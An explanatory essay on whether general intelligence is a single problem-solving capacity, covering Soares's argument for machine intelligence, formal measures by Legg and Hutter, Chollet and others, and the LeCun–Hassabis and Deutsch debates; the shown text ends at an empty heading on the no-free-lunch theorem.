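# General intelligence as a single problem-solving capacity, and the comparison with the human brain

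## The argument and four meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals in many domains, including new ones. A domain is a family of tasks that call for similar knowledge and skills, such as chess or plumbing. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers use the term in different but overlapping senses. According to a well-known argument about the future of AI, a machine could also have general intelligence, perhaps to a much higher degree, because humans have it and the brain produces it by physical means.

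The argument starts from the undisputed fact that people practise law, perform surgery, play chess and build rockets, though their distant ancestors did none of this. The brain reached its modern form and size between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, as the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out in *The brain's versatile toolbox* (1997), while farming and writing are at most about 10,000 years old. Natural selection cannot have fitted the brain to astrophysics, since a gift for it would not have led a forager to have more children. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, found this so troubling that in 1870 he gave up on an evolutionary explanation of the human mind. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager, so some "superior intelligence" must have guided human development. Few scientists accept Wallace's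 conclusion, but Pinker still called the puzzle profound in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010).

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface of the sea, but humans have outdone both in metal vehicles they designed. No baby knows how to build a submarine, so learning is most of what needs explaining. Learning here means a lasting change in what a mind or machine can do as a result of experience or data. The supplement advises judging how general something is by how much it learns, not how much it knows.

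### Soares's argument

Soares had set out the argument ten years earlier in MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Two of the four claims concern what very intelligent machines would do to the world. The other two, together with the replies to objections that Soares attaches to them, come to this:

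1. Humans can solve problems and reach goals across a very wide range of domains.
2. This ability is the work of the brain, and the brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can in principle reproduce what a physical system does, so a machine could have the ability too.
4. Human limits are not the limits of what is physically possible.
5. Machines could therefore outperform humans, and do so across many tasks.

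Soares acknowledges that the third step holds only if a version of the Church–Turing thesis is true, here the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process. Even then, the step shows only that a machine could "in principle" give the same responses as a brain, by whatever means. It leaves open whether engineers could build such a machine in a decade or in a thousand years.

On the practical question, Soares argues from evolution. The genus *Homo* split off from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which is very little time for natural selection. He concludes that whatever separates humans from chimpanzees cannot be extremely complicated, and that engineers may need only a "relatively short list of key insights". But engineers would still have to build the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain first. Soares partly answers this objection by pointing out that dolphins are clever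 too, so the building blocks of intelligence probably go back to the mouse-sized ancestor that dolphins and humans share. He finds it hard to believe that matching a mouse would take centuries.

Part of this is now out of date. In 2015 Soares wrote that nobody could yet replicate general intelligence in code. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most of today's models learned how to do so from data. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list some of what people have recently done with such models: proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to match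 a typical person on most cognitive tasks.

Genewein and colleagues also restate the last two steps. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together, because computers can gain speed and memory and make exact copies of themselves in ways brains cannot. Step 5 depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The term usually means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every domain. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine could outperform every individual human at many tasks and still fall well short of this standard.

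### Problem solving and consciousness

In this argument, "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems, not consciousness. A chess program, for example, can win a game whether or not it feels anything. Soares considers the objection that brains might have some special feature that computers lack, such as qualia (the felt qualities of experience, like the way red looks). He answers that such a feature would be irrelevant unless it stopped people from designing machines that solve problems.

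Someone could still hold that only a conscious mind can solve certain problems. Soares's answer leaves room for that view, but if it is right, there would have to be some task at which unconscious machines keep failing, and one could look for it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and they warn that intelligence and sentience may occur together in familiar creatures but separately in AI. Even if every step of Soares's argument succeeded, it would not show whether the resulting machine had experiences, or what anyone owed it.

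### Four things that "a single general capacity" can mean

People often state the first step more strongly than Soares does, saying that humans have a single general capacity for solving problems. This statement conflates at least four claims.

- (a) Wide range: humans achieve things in a great many domains, including domains new to them.
- (b) One dimension: individuals differ along a single statistical dimension, so that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others.
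- (c) One mechanism: the same mechanism does the work in all these domains. A mechanism is a set of working parts, in a brain or a program, whose interaction produces some performance.
- (d) Universal learning: the mind could in principle learn anything computable, meaning anything that a step-by-step procedure can work out.

In the first and mildest meaning, general intelligence is a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could also play Atari video games and excellent chess, but they could not fetch milk from a shop. *If Anyone Builds It*, which gives this comparison, concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists and that the idea can only be described loosely, as handling "a wider range" of environments and challenges.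 This description is good enough for comparing humans with Deep Blue, but less helpful for comparing two AI models of roughly similar breadth. For that, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, cautions that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in the real world.

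A wide range of abilities requires neither a single dimension nor a single mechanism. Suppose someone puts four programs in a box: a chess program, a route planner, a translator and a program that reads X-rays. A simple sorter identifies the type of each request and passes it to the right program. The box does four very different things well, but each program does only one of them and the sorter does none. Now suppose a hundred people build such boxes, each picking one program of each kind at random, some good and some bad. A box with an excellent translator is no more likely than any other to have an excellent chess program, so scores on the four tasks do not rise and fall together across boxes, and no single dimension summarises them.

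A team is a better example than the box, which only knows things and cannot take on a new domain. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents (AI systems that can use tools and act on their own) that has to write a financial analysis. The first agent assigns the work, the second searches for market news and company filings, the third pulls figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the analysis alone, and the same team could recombine its skills for a report nobody had requested before. The paper hypothesises that human-level general ability may first appear as such a "patchwork" of specialists. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an economic model of the same effect in human organisations,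 where no worker has both of the skills a job needs and a well-sorted team outdoes each of its members.

The coordinator, the agent that assigns the work, may be a weak spot in this example. Breaking an unfamiliar problem into parts itself looks like a rather general skill, so a defender of one mechanism could say that the mechanism has just moved into the coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that a network might manage without a central coordinator, with agents finding and borrowing one another's skills. Coordination is also hard in practice. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, researchers at OpenAI find that agents trained together easily end up working separately when they should be dividing the labour. The example still shows that claiming a system has a wide range of abilities is different from claiming it has a single mechanism. Whether a human mind is anything like a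 team is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

The claim that general intelligence is one dimension is about how individuals differ, not how wide a range of tasks they can do. If all members of a species were exact copies of each other, every one of them might master law and rocketry, yet there would be no differences in ability to summarise. Pocket calculators with batteries in various states of decay do differ along a single dimension, because the weak ones are slow at every operation and the strong ones fast, but they can only do arithmetic. In humans the dimension is the general factor, or *g*, which summarises what scores on many mental tests share. Nearly all the evidence for it, as *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* notes, comes from comparing people with each other, and the things that vary between people may vary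 less, or differently, within one person. When Serpico and Frixione asked in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?* (2018) how the psychologists' concept relates to the one AI researchers use, they described the latter as flexible, general-purpose and able to adapt to different tasks, which refers to wide range and does not mention individual differences.

Universal learning came up in a public dispute between two AI researchers, which The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said that humans only seem general to themselves. He offered chess as proof, saying that people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer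 with unlimited memory, and Hassabis argued that such a system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. The two are partly addressing different questions, because LeCun's example concerns what people achieve with the brains and time they have, while Hassabis's claim removes those limits. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through a modern chess program by hand, but would not live long enough to work out the first move. So universal learning, even if true, guarantees very little range in practice. Range also doesn't require universal learning, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, which says that human intelligence is not universal but still calls it general.

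Soares contrasts his first claim with the view that humans have only a collection of separate mental modules, each specialised for one kind of problem. He finds that view implausible because people so readily master domains foreign to their ancestors. This is not quite an argument for general intelligence as a single mechanism, because mastery of chess rules out a chess instinct but not the possibility that people play chess by combining several older faculties in a new way. Pinker holds a view of this sort. He describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who find an armadillo's burrow by the insects around its entrance, smoke the animal out and seal the other exits. They once located the tunnel by twirling a knotted vine inside it and listening at the ground. The hunt draws on intuitive ideas about animals, physics and geometry. On Pinker's account, science and law draw on the same ideas, which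 people extend by metaphor and recombine with the help of language, so most of the mental equipment used in these new domains would be old.

Soares writes that general intelligence presumably comprises several cognitive faculties and their interactions, and that what matters is that the whole makes humans far more versatile than chimpanzees. The first step of his argument therefore requires a wide range of abilities but not a single mechanism. Steps 2 to 4 do not require one either, since a computer could reproduce several faculties as well as one. Writers who reject a unified capacity can accept this much. The online essay *general intelligence is not that definite* describes thinking as an open-ended, growing stock of structures that people discover and use (words, concepts, methods of proof), but still regards the creation of a system smarter than humanity as a natural threshold to worry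 about. The essay concedes in a footnote that there does seem to be "a unity to being good at things", and that this is somewhat hard to explain if thinking consists of many diverse structures.

Step 5 is harder to support without a single mechanism. If one mechanism produced performance in every domain, improving it would improve performance everywhere at once. If there are many, each may need its own improvement, and the list of key insights could be long. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for whom general intelligence is "not a unified capacity", expect AI systems to be far above humans in some domains and below them in others. They consider a superintelligence that outperforms humans at virtually everything much less likely.

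## Formal definitions of general problem-solving ability

If a machine is far above humans in some domains and below them in others, whether it has more general intelligence than a person depends on how one adds up its successes and failures. Researchers have proposed several exact methods for this, none of which requires intelligence to be a single mechanism. The methods differ on which tasks should count and whether it matters how a system acquired its skill.

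### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter gave the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying what psychologists had meant by intelligence, they defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that definition as a formula.

An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that takes those actions and returns new observations and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. The agent can learn how well it is doing from the reward, so nobody has to explain the goal in words.

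Legg and Hutter count every computable environment in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and simple environments count for more. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, then:

universal intelligence = the sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all these environments

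Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The weighting favours simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent with little evidence has to rely on simple explanations, and Legg and Hutter wanted this strategy to succeed on average.

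Suppose only two environments exist, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.125. An all-rounder that scores 0.7 in both gets 0.7 × (0.125 + 0.031), or 0.109. The specialist scores higher overall because the first environment has four times the weight of the second.

Specialists usually do much worse than this in the full sum. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. They rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

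The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the language it is written in, or more technically on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator program, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. But K appears in an exponent, so even a small change can reorder the scores. Suppose a different language describes the first toy environment in 5 bits and the second in 3. The specialist's score falls to 0.031 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.109, so their order reverses although neither of them has changed. Here a change of two bits divides the specialist's score by four, and translators between real programming languages are far longer than two bits.

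*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by construction, though no computer could run it. The paper proves that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives a nearly perfect score. It also proves that AIXI built for one reference machine can score almost zero on another where the best agents score almost 1. The second proof uses an environment in which the action AIXI would choose first leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever. The weights are then chosen so that this environment makes up nearly the whole sum.

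Nobody would choose such weights in practice, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but no one has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One attempt was to rank machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Requiring a short translation into some ordinary language moves the arbitrary choice to that language. The formula therefore gives a definite scale only after someone picks a reference machine, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first.

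Nobody can calculate the score anyway, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would do. Much of the human brain handles input from the human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. (A more basic objection is that no finite system could be general over so vast a range.)

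The formula depends only on what an agent does, and Legg and Hutter state that it puts no limits on how the agent works inside. Leike and Hutter's paper gives an extreme example in which later rewards count for less and less. An agent that only looked up its actions in a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period would then score almost as well as AIXI, though the table would be impossibly large.

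### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also uses a table of stored answers, as an example of skill without intelligence. A program records situations in a video game with the right action for each, and in a new situation it copies the action from the most similar record. With unlimited data, the program could reach any level of skill at the game, but storing more records would never improve its ability to handle situations unlike those it had recorded.

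Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying more data. His example of the second is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when the public was allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Similarly, if a programmer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as code, the code will pass the test using only the programmer's intelligence.

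Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. Roughly, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by each task's value. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before training, measured as a share of the shortest good solution. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured in the same units. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training cases.

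Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge, take the same lessons and both reach a skill of 1. Their starting knowledge covers 0.2 of the solution, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first learner grasps each point immediately, so its experience is 0.3 and its intelligence score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to hear everything six times. Chollet counts each repetition as experience until the learner absorbs the point, so the second learner's experience is 1.8. Its intelligence score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25, a quarter of the first learner's, although the two are equally skilled.

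The formula also assigns a low score to skill that comes mainly from built-in knowledge or large amounts of data. If developers build in the solution, the system has nothing left to work out, so generalisation difficulty and the score are both near zero. If they supply enormous amounts of data to a slow learner, the experience term grows and the score shrinks. A finished skill therefore has no intelligence of its own. When a training procedure produces a neural network that plays one game, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the procedure and treats the network as its product.

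Legg and Hutter's agents have to learn too, because they do not know in advance which environment they are in. But the formula has no term for what an agent knew at the start, so prior knowledge does not count against its score. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single universal scale. He thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, and that the range relevant to humans is the only one researchers can currently assess.

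A fair comparison between humans and machines then needs similar starting knowledge on both sides. Chollet would limit this to basic expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry, which is roughly what some developmental psychologists think infants are born with. He wants tests that rely on nothing else, not even language. Like K, his quantities are lengths of shortest programs, so researchers can only approximate them.

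*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The distinction matters for the last step of Soares's argument, which is about how well machines could perform. A machine that needed a thousand lifetimes of data to learn surgery, and then outdid every surgeon, would score badly on Chollet's measure but still be what Soares predicts. Chollet agrees with Soares's second-to-last step, since he sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit.

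The box of four programs behind a sorter would score close to zero, but only because each program already contains its solution. A learner could score very well using one method for languages and a quite different one for machinery, provided both methods were efficient. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) combines Chollet's definition with Legg and Hutter's and calls the result "agnostic about substrate and mechanism".

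### Capability and generality

Both formulas produce a single number, which makes it hard to tell a system that solves a few very hard problems from one that solves many fairly easy ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead derives two numbers, capability and generality, from a plot of a system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is how close the curve comes to a step, where the system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one.

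They define generality as 1 divided by the *spread*, which is √(2M − C²). C is the capability, and M is the area under the curve when each success rate is multiplied by its difficulty. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves every task up to 5 and none above it has C = 5 and M = 12.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A system that solves half the tasks at every level also has C = 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

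Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the capability and generality of 48 people and 12 computer programs on puzzles that ask for missing letters in a series. A program called repdiff, which looks for arithmetic progressions, had higher capability than one typical human participant but lower generality. It solved some difficult series based on such progressions but failed on easy series that followed other patterns. On a different test, however, some simple learning programs had about the same capability as humans and were more general.

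Generality in this sense is also separate from the general factor, *g*, because it can be measured for a single person or machine, whereas *g* describes a population. When 496 people solved maze puzzles, a factor analysis (a search for the few dimensions that best summarise the scores) found no dominant dimension, and the largest accounted for about 12% of the variation. Some of these people were still very general, because they reliably solved mazes up to a certain difficulty and failed at harder ones.

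Researchers still have to choose how to measure a task's difficulty, and their choice can change the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they called a flower difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured difficulty by how many yes-or-no questions it took to classify the flower, the most general program used a different technique. This problem is similar to the one with reference machines, except that people can at least examine a difficulty measure and argue about whether it is sensible.

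Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their metric does not replace the idea of a broad mental capacity that influences performance on many tasks. The metric also does not presuppose such a capacity. For example, the box of four specialists would be perfectly general over its four domains if all its programs started to fail at the same difficulty.

*On the Measure of a Model*, by Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), applies this point to AI evaluation. They distinguish generality from "realism", the assumption that an underlying trait called intelligence explains a system's success. They conclude that evaluators should measure generality and need not assume the trait. That can be good advice even if such a trait does explain the breadth of real systems' abilities.

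The version of the generality formula that Dhar and colleagues use also differs from the original in that it measures how widely the solved tasks scatter around their average difficulty. A system that solved everything up to level 10 would therefore count as less general than one that solved everything up to level 5, which is surely undesirable.

### Definitions based on human abilities

Another approach is to start from what people can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of human test results. It gives them ten broad abilities:

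- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Many of the tasks, such as recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day, are easy for people. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories.

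Chollet had warned against much of this in 2019. He wanted AI researchers to borrow methods from human testing, but not to use its list of abilities as a template or to test acquired abilities such as reading and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30% of their score to general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. The two approaches differ partly because Chollet wants to find out how well a system learns, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether it can do what an educated adult can do, which includes reading. Their scale also caps each ability, so a system that surpassed every living mathematician would still get only 10% for mathematics. The score can therefore show whether a machine has reached the human range, but not how far it has gone beyond it.

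Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, is much less forgiving. With just four abilities, the two means can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders:

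| Profile | Scores (%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 100, 100, 100, 4 | 76 | 45 |
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

Fourati uses a family of means that runs from the arithmetic through the geometric to the harmonic, which penalizes low scores the most, and averages the results over the whole range. GPT-5 gets 58% on the arithmetic mean (one point more than in Hendrycks and colleagues' table), 16% on the geometric mean and 24% overall.

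GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is hard to take seriously because it depends mostly on the number used to replace a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, so its geometric mean should be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, the same profile would have scored about 39%.

The stricter average reflects the idea that the weakest part of a system can limit the whole, as when poor working memory holds back reasoning. In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two different tests have no common scale. Human amnesia is also awkward for the geometric mean, since someone who could no longer form new long-term memories would score zero even if they could still reason,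 talk and play chess. How much a weakness matters seems to depend on the task and on whether something else, such as a notebook, can compensate for it.

Neither version requires a single mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues state that human cognition is "not a monolithic capability". Fourati wants a system's abilities to be balanced but does not require them to have a common source. Ten separate programs that each got full marks for one ability would together score 100% on either average.

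## Whether any finite mind can be general

Legg and Hutter's score adds up performance over every computable environment, and no brain or computer of finite size could do well in all of them. In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about what follows from this. LeCun called human generality an illusion. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

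LeCun made his remarks in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode of 15 December. He had already called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer on the same grounds in a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He then set out the case in a paper with three other researchers, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a host of the podcast.

### LeCun's argument

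In that paper, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, consider two reasons for calling people general. An educated adult can do many different things, and humanity can train its members for "any" task, from medicine to plumbing. They reject both reasons as circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. Their own argument comes to this:

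1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. Outside that range, people perform far below what is computationally possible.
3. A brain can represent only a vanishing share of all possible functions.
4. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks does better at them.
5. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and AI developers should stop aiming for generality.

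The first premise draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess and calculus are much easier. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that what comes naturally to people is what mattered most for survival, not what is simplest. If so, people can't reliably judge how hard a task is by how easy it feels. But a mind's abilities can be uneven and still broad, and people do learn calculus even though it doesn't come naturally.

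Chess is the main evidence for the second premise. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player ever, yet writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between LeCun and James Manyika, LeCun asks how people could have general intelligence if a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. He adds that mathematicians once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better.

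This shows that people are nowhere near the best possible chess players. Whether it also shows that they are specialised depends on what one expects of a general mind. If a general mind has to beat every special-purpose device, people don't qualify, because a pocket calculator beats them at arithmetic. If it only has to cope with a wide range of tasks, people's ability to learn chess counts in favour of their being general. Goldfeder and colleagues object to judging Carlsen by human standards, but the standard they use, current machines, also depends on what happens to exist.

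The third premise rests on counting. A function here is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. If a rule takes *n* yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no output, there are 2ⁿ combinations of inputs. Either output is possible for each combination, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different rules. That makes 16 rules for two inputs, 256 for three, and a number with 309 digits for ten. A memory of B bits has only 2ᴮ possible states, so it can represent at most 2ᴮ rules. A brain that could store a million billion bits would be unable to represent every rule for sixty inputs, because a full table of answers would have more than a billion billion entries. The optic nerve alone has far more than sixty inputs, with about a million fibres.

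The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite device, including any computer. It also counts rules that nobody could want, nearly all of which are patternless lists of answers that can only be stated in full. Being unable to represent them is little handicap, much like being unable to memorise the results of a billion coin tosses.

The fourth premise has more practical consequences. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. They also point to "negative transfer", where training one neural network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks compete for its capacity. Their best example of a specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers tailored both its structure and its training to that one problem. Goldfeder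 and colleagues would not expect a system that also had to fold laundry to predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

The energy argument assumes that every task needs its own share of the budget, which is often false. A child who learns long multiplication has one method that works for infinitely many problems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also accept that a broad system might match the specialist if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Such a system would be like the box of four programs, with a wide range but no single mechanism. So the fourth premise, even if true, is a better argument against a single mechanism than against a wide range.

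### Turing machines and finite memory

Hassabis's reply, as The Decoder reports it, has a historical part as well as the argument from Turing machines, which runs as follows:

1. A Turing machine can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains are approximate Turing machines, and so are AI foundation models (large models that learn from broad data and can then do many tasks).
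3. Both can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

People, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Hassabis finds this more remarkable than the fact that Carlsen, with limited memory and limited time for each move, does not play chess perfectly.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine looks up the symbol under the head in the table, which determines what to write there, which way to move and what state to enter next. To check whether a row of opening and closing brackets all pair up, for example, the head moves right to the first closing bracket and crosses it out, then goes back to the nearest opening bracket and crosses that out too. It repeats this until a bracket has no partner or none are left. A handful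 of rules is enough for rows of any length, because the tape never runs out. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and do what that machine would do. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory were unlimited.

Without the tape, a machine with three bits of memory reads each bracket once and has only eight possible states. A row can begin with anything from zero to eight opening brackets, which makes nine cases, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. It will then give the same answer for both when the same closing brackets follow, even if those brackets are right for one and wrong for the other. A machine with more memory can handle longer rows, but it will eventually fail in the same way.

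A brain on its own has the same problem, though it has vastly more states. Pencil and paper help because they work as a sort of tape. AI models have a similar limit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input. It can also take in only a finite amount of text, so it is not a full Turing machine even when it writes out its reasoning step by step. They suggest that future models could have external memory, which would also work as a kind of tape.

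LeCun can concede the second premise without weakening his argument much. Very simple devices also become universal once they have an endless tape, so universality does not distinguish a gifted mind from a dull one. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal, but they say the issue doesn't matter, because finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

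The step from the premises to the conclusion has a more serious gap, because running any program one is given is different from finding the right program from data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites an old result that for every computable method of prediction there is a computable sequence on which it does terribly. For example, a learner might predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s by guessing 1 if it has seen more 1s than 0s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each digit is the opposite of the learner's guess. The learner first guesses 0, so the string begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. This evens the count, so the learner guesses 0 again, and the string continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The learner gets every digit wrong, even though a child could predict the pattern.

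Defeating a better learner may require a more complicated string, but the same method always produces one. So no single computable learner can discover every computable pattern from examples alone, however much time, memory and data it has. A universal machine can follow any such pattern once someone supplies the rule, so Hassabis's conclusion holds if "learning" includes being told how to do something, but not if it means working out the rule from examples.

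### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks instead that people are universal because they can create explanations. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes someone who watches another person make a fire. The fire-maker cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. To imitate this, the observer has to guess what each action is for and then correct the guesses, since most are wrong at first. Deutsch thinks that all new knowledge, including science, comes from this process of guessing and criticism.

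He also thinks the ability is older than modern humans, and that for hundreds of thousands of years people used it almost entirely to copy their elders. If so, it evolved because it helped people preserve useful knowledge. The advantages of innovation cannot explain why it evolved, because in a typical generation nobody benefited from innovation. This would be one answer to Wallace's puzzle, because an ability to understand what other people are doing could later be used for physics.

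Deutsch's argument about machines is close to Hassabis's. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can make up for both. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that there can be only one type of person, the universal explainer. If he is right, no machine could have thoughts that are beyond humans in the way that human thoughts are beyond insects.

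*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, contains several objections. People cannot wipe their brains and reload them, so some inborn structure might permanently limit what they can think. Finite memory might also limit which theories a person can hold in mind, in which case a difference in the amount of memory would amount to a difference in kind. One commenter says that with endless paper and time they could probably compute an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without understanding the result. The commenter also says they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but would not have known why anyone would do it.

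The objection about understanding is the hardest to answer, because Deutsch argues from premises about computation to a conclusion about explanation. A person can emulate a program by working through it by hand without understanding what it does. Deutsch's argument also requires that the same person could come to understand it, which the universality of computers does not establish.

His claim is also hard to test. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer brought up people who fail at simple tasks, such as reading a driver's license. Deutsch answered that if this is true of 24% of the population, the cause is definitely their software and not their hardware. But if one can always blame a failure on software, it is unclear what failure would count against universality.

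Deutsch agrees with LeCun about chess programs but disagrees with him about people. He says that every improvement in chess programs since 1948 has come from confining their search more narrowly to promising moves. A general intelligence could decide not to play, choose an interesting move over a winning one, or invent a new game.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

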